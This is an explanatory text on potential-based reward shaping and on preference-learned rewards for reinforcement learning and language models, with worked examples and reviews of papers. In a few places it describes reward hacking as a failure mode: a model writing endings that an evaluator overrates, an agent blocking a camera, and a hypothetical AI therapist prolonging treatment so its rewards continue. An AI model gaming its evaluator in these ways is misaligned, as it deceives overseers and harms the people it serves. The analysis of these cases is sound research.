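Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved the central result in 1999. It concerns any term F(s, a, s′) added to the reward, and the lecture notes *Inverse RL* give both halves of the theorem. If F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for some function Φ, then the same policies are optimal with and without F, whatever the environment's rewards and transition probabilities. If F does not have this form, there is some environment in which no policy that is optimal with F is optimal without it.

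The first half follows from adding up the extra payments over an episode that visits the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of every state between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs, so it cancels. If Φ is 0 at the end, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent cannot influence where it starts, so shaping lowers the return of every policy from s₀ by the same amount. The cancellation happens in every episode, so it also holds on average when transitions are random. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the theorem, Klassen (2016) points out that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, since a policy 0.1 short of the optimum is still exactly 0.1 short after shaping.

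For the second half, take an extra payment F and let e be the end state. Define Φ(s) as −F(s, e), which makes the formula correct for every step that goes straight to the end. If F is not a difference of potentials, some step from s₁ to s₂ must break the formula, which means that

F(s₁, s₂) + γF(s₂, e) ≠ F(s₁, e)

A detour through s₂ therefore collects a different total extra reward from the direct step. Consider an environment with only these two routes. If the detour collects 0.3 more in extra reward, we can set the true reward of the direct route to be 0.15 higher. The direct route is then best, but the agent takes the detour. The same construction works if F assigns different extra rewards to two actions that lead to the same state.

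This half concerns added rewards that must be safe in every environment. A designer who knows the task has more freedom, and Skalse and colleagues describe all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. In the running example, a bonus of 0.05 for "stay" is not a difference of potentials, but it leaves the best plan unchanged because staying forever is worth only 0.5, less than the 0.9 for going on. A bonus of 0.1 makes staying forever worth 1, which changes the best plan. The designer has to know the solution already to find the limit between safe and unsafe bonuses.

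### Using the optimal value as the potential

Ng and colleagues suggested using an estimate of the optimal value as Φ. In the running example the optimal values are 0.9 for A and 1 for B, and Φ is 0 at the end.

| Action | Reward | Extra payment | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| go | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 | 0 |
| stay | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09 | −0.09 |
| finish | 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| back | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19 | −0.19 |

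When the potential is the optimal value function V, the expected shaped reward, r + γV(s′) − V(s), is by definition the optimal advantage. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* that this potential is the best possible one for assigning credit, because it lets an agent recognize a mistake immediately.

Anyone who knew the optimal values would already have solved the task, so Zou and colleagues learn a potential from related tasks, such as mazes with different layouts, and apply it to new ones. The learned potential will contain errors. These can mislead an agent that considers only the next reward, but they do not change the optimal policies of an agent that considers the full horizon.

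### The conditions

The guarantee depends on details that are easy to get wrong in code. The table compares the return for finishing from B with the return for going back and forth between B and A forever. The agent's own discount factor is 0.9 throughout.

| Setting | Finish from B | Never finish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct shaping with the optimal values | 0 | −1 |
| Same shaping, but without the true reward | −1 | −1 |
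| Φ = 2 in A and B, with the payment computed as Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | −1 | 0 |
| Optimal values as Φ, but Φ = −2 at the end | −1.8 | −1 |

The true reward has to stay in the sum. Without it, every policy has the same return, −Φ(s₀), so the agent has no reason to prefer one over another. It also has to be the right reward, because shaping preserves the optimum of a flawed reward too. In the Camera Dropbox grid world described earlier, no choice of Φ would stop a fully optimized agent from blocking the camera.

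The discount factor in the shaping reward must match the agent's own. If a designer leaves it out, the shaping rewards no longer cancel, and the agent in effect receives an extra (1 − γ)Φ for every state it visits after the first. In the third row of the table, this extra reward makes looping worth more than finishing. With the correct discount, the same potential gives −1 for finishing and −2 for looping, so the agent finishes.

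If episodes can go on forever, Φ must also be bounded so that the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to 0. A probability of success is always bounded, but a raw score may not be. For the undiscounted case, Klassen also assumes that every policy eventually reaches the end.

The last row of the table shows why Φ has to be 0 where episodes end. "Finish" gives 1 + 0.9 × (−2) − 1 = −1.8, while looping forever gives a total of only −1, so the agent never finishes. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two end states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The reward plus the discounted potential is 1,000γ for entering the first state and 100 + 10γ for entering the second, so the agent prefers the state with no reward whenever γ exceeds about 0.1.

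The solution is to set Φ to 0 at the last state and still give the shaping reward on the last step. Grześ had earlier proposed dropping that reward, but this leaves the potential of the second-to-last state uncancelled instead. Φ should also be 0 at the last state when training cuts an episode off after a fixed number of steps. A state where one episode stops can keep its usual potential in other episodes.

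For a language model, a natural way of writing the program violates this condition. If the programmer simply adds up differences of the evaluator's scores, the final score remains in the total. Since the evaluator gives its highest scores to finished solutions that look correct, the model then has an incentive to write endings that the evaluator overrates.

### Shaping as a head start

Wiewiora proved in 2003 that shaping with a fixed potential Φ is equivalent to changing the learner's initial estimates. The proof concerns Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of every action value. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action taken part of the way towards r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′). Suppose one learner receives shaping rewards on top of the true reward, while another receives only the true reward but starts with Φ(s) added to each of its estimates. If both have the same experiences,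 their estimates change by the same amounts and so always differ by exactly Φ(s).

In the running example, let Φ be the optimal values, and let both learners move their estimates halfway towards the target at each update. The shaped learner starts with all estimates at 0. When it tries "stay", it receives −0.09 and lowers its estimate to −0.045. The other learner starts with estimates of 0.9 in A. When it tries "stay", its target is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so its estimate falls to 0.855. The two estimates for "stay" still differ by 0.9.

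Adding the same amount to the estimate of every action in a state does not change which action has the highest estimate. Both learners therefore choose actions with the same probabilities under the usual selection rules, including those that sometimes explore at random. Wiewiora concludes that a learner with a table of estimates has no need for shaping rewards if it starts its estimates at Φ. Shaping is still useful for neural networks, where it can be hard to set all the initial estimates to chosen values.

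The equivalence also explains why a bad potential does no permanent harm. It has the same effect as starting the agent with mistaken guesses, which the agent eventually corrects from experience.

### Why learning can still be slow

The learner may take a long time to find the optimal policy if the evaluator is poor. Suppose the evaluator gives A a potential of 5 and B a potential of 0. The shaped learner, which again moves its estimates halfway to the target at each update, tries each action in A once. "Go" gives a shaped reward of −5, so its estimate falls to −2.5. "Stay" gives −0.5, so its estimate falls to only −0.25. A learner that always picks the action with the higher estimate now has to stay in A 13 more times before "go" looks better. If training stops before then, the resulting agent never leaves A. The theorem still holds, but it describes the optimal policies, not the policy a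 learner has partway through training.

A perfect potential does not guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to cross a 25×25 grid with the optimal values as Φ. With initial value estimates of 1 or −1, it still had not converged after 100,000 steps. The shaped reward is 0 for the best actions and slightly negative for the others. An agent that starts at 1 lowers its estimate of every action it tries, so it has to try them all, possibly several times. An agent that starts at −1 raises its estimate of almost any action it tries, so it tends to repeat whichever poor action it tried first. Müller and Kudenko argue that the best starting point is slightly below 0, because a best action then stands out as soon as the agent has tried it.

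Since initial estimates are hard to control in a neural network, they propose adding a constant to Φ in every state except end states. This shifts the shaped reward of all non-final steps by the same amount, which can have the same effect as better initial estimates. But steps into an end state shift by a different amount, so an agent may rush towards any ending it has found or avoid all endings, including the goal, for much of its training.

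Discounting can also turn a small improvement into a penalty. With γ = 0.99, a step that raises an evaluator's score from 0.800 to 0.805 gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.805 − 0.8, or about −0.003. The score has to rise by more than 0.008 before the reward becomes positive. This doesn't change the best policy, but early in training it can discourage a series of small, useful steps.

### Potentials that change during training

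A learned evaluator often changes while the agent trains, for example when developers add new labels. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that the guarantee survives if the payment is

γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s)

where Φₜ is the potential at the moment the agent arrives in s, and Φₜ₊₁ is the potential when it arrives in s′. Each arrival then adds the same number that the next departure subtracts. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* use the same form for tasks in which costs depend on the time step.

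A program that uses the newest evaluator for both terms breaks this rule. If B has a score of 1 when the agent arrives and 0.5 when it leaves, the agent gains 1 but gives back only 0.5. Many algorithms also store old steps and train on them again later, which mixes rewards from different versions of the evaluator. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of changing reward signals and examines which guarantees still hold with such stored data and other features of modern training. The paper leaves open how quickly a signal can change without making the learner unstable.

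### Trying to turn any advice into a potential

People often find it easier to say which actions they like than to give every state a score. In 2015 Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert such advice into a potential automatically. Their method learns a function Φ(s, a) of states and actions, which is the action value for the negative of the advice. Once learning has converged,

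Φ(s, a) = −advice + γΦ(s′, a′)

on average, so the difference γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals the advice itself. The agent appears to receive arbitrary advice in a safe form. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that the optimal policy would not change if Φ started at 0.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found the error in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020). The shaping rewards cancel as before, but the leftover term is the current Φₜ(s, a), not its initial value. That term differs between the actions in a state, so it can change which action looks best. Once Φ has converged, the agent is adding up raw advice. If an adviser in the running example gives 1 for "back" and 0 for everything else, the loop "back, go" is worth about 5.3 and the agent never finishes.

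Behboudian and colleagues tested this in a 2×2 grid with advice that rewarded moving away from the goal. The agent never learned the best route, even with extra exploration. Adding Φₜ(s, a) back when the agent chose an action restored the best policy. But with this correction, good advice made learning slower than no advice. Positive advice makes Φ more and more negative, so the correction subtracts more from a recommended action's value than the earlier shaping rewards had added.

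Their alternative, called policy invariant explicit shaping, does not change the reward. The agent learns one set of action values from the true reward and another from the advice. It chooses actions by a weighted sum of the two, and the weight on the advice falls steadily to 0. Good advice sped up learning on a 20×20 grid and in a cart-pole balancing task, and bad advice did not prevent the agent from finding the best policy in the small grid. But Behboudian and colleagues matched the rate of decay to the quality of the advice, reducing the weight to 0 over 5 episodes for the bad adviser and 50 for the good one. A designer who does not know how good the advice is would have to guess how fast to reduce the weight.

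### Where recent methods get their potentials

An agent that learns values can use its own current estimate as the potential. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) does this, multiplying the estimate by a constant η, which requires changing only one line of code. In tests on 40 Atari games, the median score rose from 45% to 60% of human performance. With the best η for each game, scores improved by more than 10% in 21 games and got worse in six. This game-by-game comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the best of six settings was picked after seeing the results.

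The theory does not cover the settings that worked best. Adamczyk and colleagues prove convergence for η between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), an upper limit of about 0.005 at the γ of 0.99 used for Atari. The best overall setting was about 2, roughly 400 times that limit. The method gives the agent no new information about the task, so the gains must come from how the learning algorithm behaves. For one simple algorithm, Adamczyk and colleagues show that the method amounts to changing the learning rate and the scale of the reward.

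*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends reward shaping beyond potentials. It works with exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. The method estimates values for the true reward and the bonus separately, and adjusts a bonus only if the bonus would make a poor action look good or a good one look poor. This doesn't contradict Ng and colleagues' theorem, because the adjustment depends on the particular task's rewards and transitions.

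The test was Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which an agent rarely finds any reward without help. An earlier method, which pays exploration bonuses throughout the episode and subtracts them all on the last step so that they cancel, never scored a point. Because of discounting, the final deduction must grow with episode length. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, a bonus on the first step requires a deduction about 23,000 times as large. Explicit shaping did well at first but declined as its weight approached 0. One version of the new method, which phases in the adjustments during training, scored higher than the plain exploration bonus over 20 runs of each (p = 0.038).

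The guarantee that Forbes and colleagues prove is weaker than that of potential-based shaping, which preserves the optimal policies however wrong Φ is. Their proof assumes accurate value estimates and a training algorithm that settles on stable policies. An agent with poor estimates may adjust the wrong bonuses.

A language model can also supply the potential. In Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, a model splits a task into subgoals and rates the agent's progress towards the current subgoal g from 0 to 1. The agent receives

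r + γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

Hounwanou and colleagues argue that wrong ratings can slow learning but cannot change the optimal policies, which would be true if the subgoal never changed. When the agent completes g and moves on to g′, it has just received credit for Φ(s′, g), but its next step subtracts Φ(s′, g′), so the two terms may not cancel. If the finished subgoal scores 1 and the new one scores 0, for example, the agent keeps a bonus each time the subgoal changes. Using the new subgoal in the first term, as γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g), would restore the cancellation.

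They also checked their claim on a task with three states and four different potentials, and the best policy stayed the same each time. For the potential that is 1 everywhere, they report a shaped value of 0.71. With Φ = 0 at the end state, the correct value would be 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so the end state must have kept its potential of 1. These potentials happened not to change the best policy, but an end-state potential below about −1.7 would have. The study provides no evidence about speed, because they switched off shaping in their reinforcement learning experiment to save computation.

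### Progress rewards for language models

In *Rewarding Progress*, the source of the earlier definition of progress, Setlur and colleagues apply differences of value to mathematical reasoning. They measure progress as the change a step makes in the chance that a separate language model, the prover μ, reaches a correct answer. Training gives each step this change, the prover's advantage Advμ(s, a), as a bonus and also rewards a correct final answer.

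The prover has to differ from the policy π during training. If they were the same, the bonus would be Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s), which only enlarges the existing differences between actions and adds no new information. A prover that always succeeds or always fails is also useless, because no step changes its chance of success. Setlur and colleagues often use a best-of-K version of the starting model as the prover. With K = 4, a step that doubles the model's success rate from 10% to 20% raises the prover's from 34% to 59%, so useful steps on hard problems stand out more. A prover weaker than the policy can also help, as long as its chance of success varies from step to step.

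Whether this is potential-based shaping depends on how training credits the bonus. Let R be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and let α be the weight on progress. If training added up the bonuses over the whole solution, all the intermediate forecasts would cancel, leaving a total of

R + α(R − Vμ(s₀)) = (1 + α)R − αVμ(s₀)

With exact values, this meets the theorem's conditions because the true reward is included, there is no discounting, the values lie between 0 and 1, and the actual result replaces the last forecast. The best solutions therefore don't change.

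In the method's training objective, however, each step gets credit for its own progress but not for the progress of later steps. The quantity that reinforces a step is

Qπ(s, a) + α Advμ(s, a)

For example, with α = 1, a policy might have two possible next steps from a state where the prover succeeds 70% of the time. After step X, the policy succeeds 50% of the time and the prover 60%. After step Y, the policy succeeds 40% of the time and the prover 90%. X gets 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 and Y gets 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so training favours Y even though the policy currently does better after X. Under potential-based shaping, the expected later shaping rewards would cancel Y's lead, and training would favour X.

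This departure from the theorem also makes the bonus informative. If each step received credit for all later progress too, its expected credit would be (1 + α)Qπ(s, a) minus a term that doesn't depend on the action. The prover would then have no effect on which steps training favours on average, although it might reduce noise. Because the method credits only immediate progress, it encourages the policy to explore steps from which the prover has succeeded.

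Setlur and colleagues report that reinforcement learning with progress rewards was five to six times as sample-efficient as training on final outcomes alone, and over 6% more accurate. These results support using the prover to guide exploration, but the theorem does not guarantee that the method works with an inaccurate evaluator. If the evaluator overrates a half-finished solution, the step that produced it gets too much credit, and other steps get too little when the score is later corrected. Exact values reduce this risk because a step after which no correct answer is possible has a value of 0 for both the policy and the prover. A learned evaluator can give such a step a high score, and the policy can learn to produce more steps like it.

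## When an advantage learned from preferences is used as a reward

Shaping a reward with the optimal values turns it into the optimal advantage. A developer who tries to learn a reward from human preferences may also end up with an advantage, depending on what people compare when they judge two stretches of behaviour.

### Two accounts of a preference

Christiano and colleagues assume that people compare the partial return, the sum of the rewards within each segment. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people compare regret, which measures how far a segment departs from the best possible behaviour. Let R₁ and R₂ be the partial returns of two segments, D₁ and D₂ their regrets, and logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). The chance that a person prefers segment 1 is then

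partial return: logistic(R₁ − R₂)

regret: logistic(D₂ − D₁)

The first line is the Bradley–Terry formula in another form. The regret of a segment is

D = Σ [V(sₜ) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)] = −Σ Adv(sₜ, aₜ)

where V, Q and Adv are the optimal state value, action value and advantage. A best action adds nothing to the regret, and any other action adds to it.

In the running example, "finish" in B earns a reward of 1 and "go" in A earns 0, so the partial-return account predicts that 73% of people will choose "finish" over "go". The regret account predicts an even split, because each is the best action available. Between "go" and "stay" in A, partial return predicts a tie because both earn 0, while regret slightly favours "go", at 52%. If every reward were ten times as large, that figure would rise to 71%, because the size of the rewards also determines how noisy the choices are.

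Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference between partial return and regret with two cars near a brick wall. One is speeding towards the wall, and the other has just escaped with a scrape. The first car has the higher partial return because only the second has lost anything so far. Buying a winning lottery ticket also has a high partial return, but judged by regret, the purchase is a poor decision whether or not the ticket wins.

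The accounts agree when transitions are deterministic, nothing is discounted, and both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the episode. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) therefore simulates preferences between whole episodes. Comparing whole episodes makes it harder for the learner to determine which steps deserve credit.

### What people seem to compare

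To test the two accounts, Knox and colleagues taught people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk a delivery game on a 10×10 grid. Reaching the destination paid 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move cost 1 or 2, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Participants first drove the vehicle, then each judged 40 to 50 pairs of short paths. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

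Cross-entropy loss measures how well each account predicted people's answers, and lower is better. The loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing, which corresponds roughly to giving the observed answer a probability of 57%, 54% and 50%. Regret predicts better, but it leaves much of what people chose unexplained. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to favour the path that led to a better position, which partial return alone cannot explain.

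Rewards learned with the regret formula also led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned with the partial-return formula when there were few preferences. With large training sets, both formulas did well. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to help the partial-return method, which did worse than random driving without that batch.

Preferences based on regret can also carry more information than preferences based on partial return. For example, a gamble with even odds of winning 11 or losing 10 is better than refusing to play, but one with even odds of winning 9 or losing 10 is worse. Someone who always picks the higher partial return ranks winning above refusing and refusing above losing in both cases, so their choices don't show which gamble is worth taking. Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of preferences based on regret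 always determines the optimal policies.

People's answers also depend on how researchers ask. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, found that participants in a similar game leaned towards regret without special training. Their choices moved towards whichever quantity, regret or partial return, they were shown for each path (in groups of about 40) or taught to calculate (in groups of ten). Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers towards partial return, but asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. Training in regret did not carry over to a new game, perhaps because calculating it was tiring. The groups were small, but the results suggest that question wording and labeller training affect what an evaluator learns.

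A more fundamental criticism is that people's preferences can rest on mistaken beliefs. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a person who wants a robot to reach a treasure and prefers that it move left, wrongly thinking that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, close to the treasure. A learner that assumes that preferences reflect regret and correct beliefs must infer a reward on the left, where there is none.

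Marklund and Van Roy instead add the person's own forecast of later reward to the partial return, and call the total the bootstrapped return. The forecast then contains the person's mistake, and the learned reward can still be right. *SP3O* (2026) similarly criticizes regret for assuming that evaluators know or can estimate advantages, and uses a preference formula that lies between partial return and regret. These criticisms matter most for tasks that people understand poorly, unlike the delivery game, where the researchers had taught everyone the rules.

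### Why an exact advantage is a safe reward

The 2023 paper by Knox and colleagues asks what happens if people follow regret but a developer assumes partial return. The usual training method looks for a function g of single steps that makes

logistic(Σg over segment 1 − Σg over segment 2)

match the observed choices. The developer calls g a reward. But if people follow regret, the formula that generated their choices has the optimal advantage in the place of g. With enough data, the method therefore learns an advantage.

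Suppose it learns the advantage exactly, and an agent then adds it up as reward. The highest advantage in every state is 0, so no policy can collect more than 0, and a policy that always takes a best action collects exactly 0. The optimal value of every state under this reward is therefore 0. The action value is

Q(s, a) = Adv(s, a) + γ × 0 = Adv(s, a)

so the best actions are the same as before, whatever the discount factor. This agrees with the shaping theorem.

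Training a policy on this reward is unnecessary, though, because choosing the action with the highest advantage in each state already gives the best behaviour. Adding up the scores is also safe only if the highest advantage in every state is 0, which the usual training method doesn't enforce.

### A constant that preferences cannot see

Preferences between segments of equal length don't determine the advantage's additive constant, so the learned advantage may be too high or too low by any constant c. The table shows the running example with c = 0.2 and γ = 0.9.

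| | Exact advantages | With 0.2 added |
|---|---|---|
| go (in A) | 0 | 0.2 |
| stay (in A) | −0.09 | 0.11 |
| finish (in B) | 0 | 0.2 |
| back (in B) | −0.19 | 0.01 |
| Total from B for finishing | 0 | 0.2 |
| Total from B for never finishing | −1 | 1.0 |

A one-step agent still chooses "go" and then "finish". An agent that adds up the scores never finishes, because 1.0 is more than 0.2.

As in the shaping example, exact advantages add up to −1 on any endless path from B. The constant adds c at every step, which comes to c / (1 − 0.9) = 10c. Finishing at once gives c. The agent therefore prefers never to finish when

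10c − 1 > c

which happens once c exceeds 1/9, or about 0.11.

A negative constant pushes the agent towards ending the episode, which does no harm here because the only way to end it is the correct way. If A also had a "quit" action that ended the episode with no reward, quitting would have an advantage of −0.9. Quitting would then give c − 0.9, and "go, finish" would give 1.9c, so the agent would quit if c were below −1.

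### How often the mistake matters

Knox and colleagues tested the consequences in 90 small gridworlds, using preferences they generated by computer from the regret formula. They varied the number of preferences (10, 100 or 1,000), the length of the segments (one or two steps), and whether the choices contained noise, for a total of 1,080 runs. In each run they learned an advantage and used it in two ways, by taking the highest-scoring action at each step and by finding the policy with the highest total score.

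The two methods performed equally well in 1,005 runs. In the other 75, the researchers looked at the loop with the highest total score. These tasks had no discounting, so a positive loop makes an agent that adds up scores continue forever, while if every loop is negative the agent ends the episode. Continuing forever is harmful when the task's best plan ends, and ending is harmful when the best plan goes on. The sign of the best loop and the kind of task together predicted which method would do better in 73 of the 75 runs. In the remaining two, both methods were close to optimal. (The table that states this prediction in the paper has the winners the other way round, which contradicts the explanation in the text.)

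Adding up the scores sometimes worked better than one-step selection. An inaccurate advantage can trap a one-step agent in a loop, and a bias towards ending the episode can get it out. But this benefit is accidental, and Knox and colleagues warn developers against relying on it. They do not know what determines whether the best loop's total score is positive or negative.

One repair is to subtract the highest score in each state from all the scores there, which restores the maximum of 0. With this change, the two methods behaved identically in all 90 gridworlds. Knox and colleagues still advise against it because the preferences may have come from partial return. If they did, the learned scores in the running example would be true rewards, and subtracting the maximum in B would turn the 1 for "finish" into 0, making it as good to stay in A forever as to finish.

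They prefer to include steps after the end of an episode. The final state then leads only to itself, with a reward fixed at 0, and segments may extend into it. The constant now affects the predicted preferences. For example, two possible segments from B are "finish" followed by one such empty step, and "back, go". Their exact totals are 0 and −0.19, so 55% of people should prefer to finish. With 0.2 added to the ordinary steps, the totals become 0.2 and 0.21, and the predicted share falls just below half. If the data don't match this prediction, fitting them pushes the constant back down.

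In 30 gridworlds with three-step segments, including these steps moved the highest score in each state closer to 0, though not exactly to 0, and the effect was larger with more data. Performance improved considerably when the agent added up the scores, but including the steps still leaves some bias for or against ending the episode.

### When values get into the reward

An exact advantage is harmless as a reward, but an exact state value may not be. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this with a three-state example. An agent waits in an ordinary state, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and reaches a goal state with a large reward before returning to the ordinary state. It can also stay in the intermediate state indefinitely.

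Suppose the goal gives a reward of 20 and the agent has a 1% chance of leaving the ordinary state at each attempt. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and yields a total reward of 19, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the learned reward for the intermediate state is 1 instead of −1, because people see that it leads to the goal. Under the learned reward, staying there yields 1 per step, compared with about 0.21 for the full cycle, so the agent stays. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing even a little value into the reward has this effect if the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit.

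They also show how ordinary preference training can produce such a reward. If people compare single steps from the same state by bootstrapped return, and the evaluator scores only the state each step leads to, it learns the value of that state plus a constant. An evaluator that scored actions could fit the same choices with an advantage. Whether it is safe to add up an evaluator's scores can therefore depend on the evaluator's form, even when the preferences are identical.

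In 2018, Borja Ibarz and colleagues trained an agent to play the game Montezuma's Revenge using a learned reward. The agent had to use a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues explain that the agent received the learned reward for being close to success, and that completing the level would have ended that reward.

### Fine-tuning a chatbot as one-step selection

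Chatbot developers treat each reply as a single action and set γ to 0, even though the conversation continues. The partial-return account does not justify this.

The regret account assumes that people prefer the reply that is the better decision, considering the rest of the conversation. If so, the score is an advantage, and maximizing it one reply at a time is correct. Knox and colleagues point out that the training program is the same under both accounts and only the meaning of the score changes.

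Developers often use reinforcement learning to write the reply token by token, with a reward of 0 for every token except the last, which receives the evaluator's score. The procedure is still a search for one high-scoring action, even though it takes many steps, because the person responds only to the finished reply.

This reading would help explain why the method works so well. But the direct evidence for regret comes from people judging paths in simple games, and people who rate chatbot replies may not think about the conversation in the same way.

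The difference would matter if developers optimized a chatbot over whole conversations. Adding a constant to the scores of all replies to one prompt doesn't change how those replies compare, and the constant can differ for each prompt, so scores from different points in a conversation need not be comparable. Suppose a complete answer scores 2 and ends the conversation, while half an answer scores 1.5 and leads the user to ask for the rest, which scores another 2. Choosing the highest-scoring reply at each step would select the complete answer, but splitting the answer has a higher total, 3.5 against 2, so training on the total would favour unnecessary turns. If the scores were shifted so that the best reply to each prompt scored 0, the complete answer would total 0 and the split answer −0.5, and training would favour the complete answer.

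Subtracting the score of the best possible reply is impractical because it requires finding that reply for every prompt. Knox and colleagues suggest learning a true reward with the regret formula, but the learner must then estimate optimal advantages for a reward that changes at every training step. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, preferences over multi-turn conversations are not yet widely used in training.

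Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists often ask such patients to resist a compulsion for a minute at first and then for longer. If the evaluator rewards each short success, an AI therapist trained to maximize total reward could keep repeating the one-minute exercise, because a cured patient would stop coming and the rewards would end.

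### Learning a policy without a reward

A developer who expects preferences to follow regret can skip the reward and learn the policy directly. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, do this with maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which gives the agent a bonus for keeping its choices random. With α as the weight on that bonus, the optimal policy satisfies

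Adv(s, a) = α log π(a | s)

They put the right-hand side into the regret formula and adjust the policy until it predicts the observed preferences. This is ordinary supervised learning, with no separate reward and no simulated episodes. It also removes the undetermined constant, because the probabilities of all actions in a state must sum to 1. With α = 1, adding 0.2 to every advantage would multiply each probability by 1.22, so they would sum to 1.22 instead of 1.

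In six simulated robot-arm tasks with one label per comparison pair, the method beat a reward-based alternative on five when it received numerical descriptions of the scene. With images, it ran 1.6 times as fast as the alternative and used less than a quarter as many parameters. But the researchers had generated the preferences from estimated regret, which matches the method's assumption, so the test favoured the method.

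Results with human preferences were mixed. On one dataset from a simulated hopping robot, the method scored 109 against 89 for the reward-based alternative, but on one from a walking robot it scored 48 against 72. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the walking preferences did not follow regret, because a single person produced them using rules planned in advance.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular way to train language models on preferences without a separate evaluator, is the special case in which each segment is a single action and both segments start in the same state. *From r to Q∗* (2024) considers the individual tokens of a reply. Adding a given token to a text always produces the same new text, so each reward function in this setting corresponds to exactly one optimal action-value function. Token-level action values therefore determine the rewards, through the earlier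 formula for turning any score into an equivalent reward.

Later work questions which future the regret formula should use. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) objects that earlier methods treat recorded behaviour as though the optimal policy had produced it. If a good step led to a bad result because a weak policy carried on from there, the learner may blame chance in the environment. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, therefore measure regret as

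V(s) − Qμ(s, a)

where V is still the optimal value and μ is the policy that produced the text.

They compared their regret method with several others on five sets of mathematics problems. With the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B, the regret method reached 65.5% on the MATH competition problems, against 56.7% for DPO. KTO, which learns from separate good and bad labels and does not use regret, reached 67.4% and was ahead on all five sets. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the regret method beat KTO on four of the five.

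These preferences came from checking which answers were correct, so the results measure how well the formula works as a training objective. They provide little evidence about whether people judge by regret, and KTO's strong results show that a method can do well without assuming they do.

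## Looking ahead and scoring the last state

An agent that uses a model of the environment to plan H steps ahead counts each future reward only once if it applies the evaluator only to the last simulated state. A plan's total is

Σ γᵗrₜ + γᴴV(s_H)

where H is the planning horizon and the sum adds up the task's own rewards from the H simulated steps. The agent normally takes only the first action of the best plan, then plans again from the state it reaches. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that two very different fields share this design. Engineers have long used it to control chemical plants, and AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, uses it to choose moves. AlphaZero's network can also pick a move instantly, without search, but it plays much worse that way.

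A state value suits the last position because it estimates the rewards that the simulation leaves out, and it must be on the same scale as those rewards. Suppose an evaluator overrates both states of the running example by 1, giving 1.9 to A and 2 to B. Looking one step ahead from B, the agent compares 1 for "finish" with 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71 for "back", so it turns back. With a horizon of H steps, the final value is discounted by 0.9ᴴ, so a plan that never finishes is worth at most 2 × 0.9ᴴ. At H = 8 this is 0.86, less than the 1 available from B or the 0.9 available from A, so the agent goes to B and finishes even though the evaluator's error is unchanged.

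If the final score is the exact value of some policy π, the planning agent does at least as well as π. *Beyond the One-Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018) proves this for any horizon, extending the policy improvement theorem for one-step selection. A longer horizon can also reduce the number of improvement rounds needed. For example, starting from the values of the policy that always turns back at B, one-step selection may need two rounds to reach the best plan, but a two-step planner finds "go, finish" immediately.

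### The link to shaping and one-step selection

A planner that adds up shaped rewards over H steps makes the same choices. The potentials between the first and last states cancel, as in the proof of the shaping theorem, which leaves

Σ γᵗrₜ + γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀)

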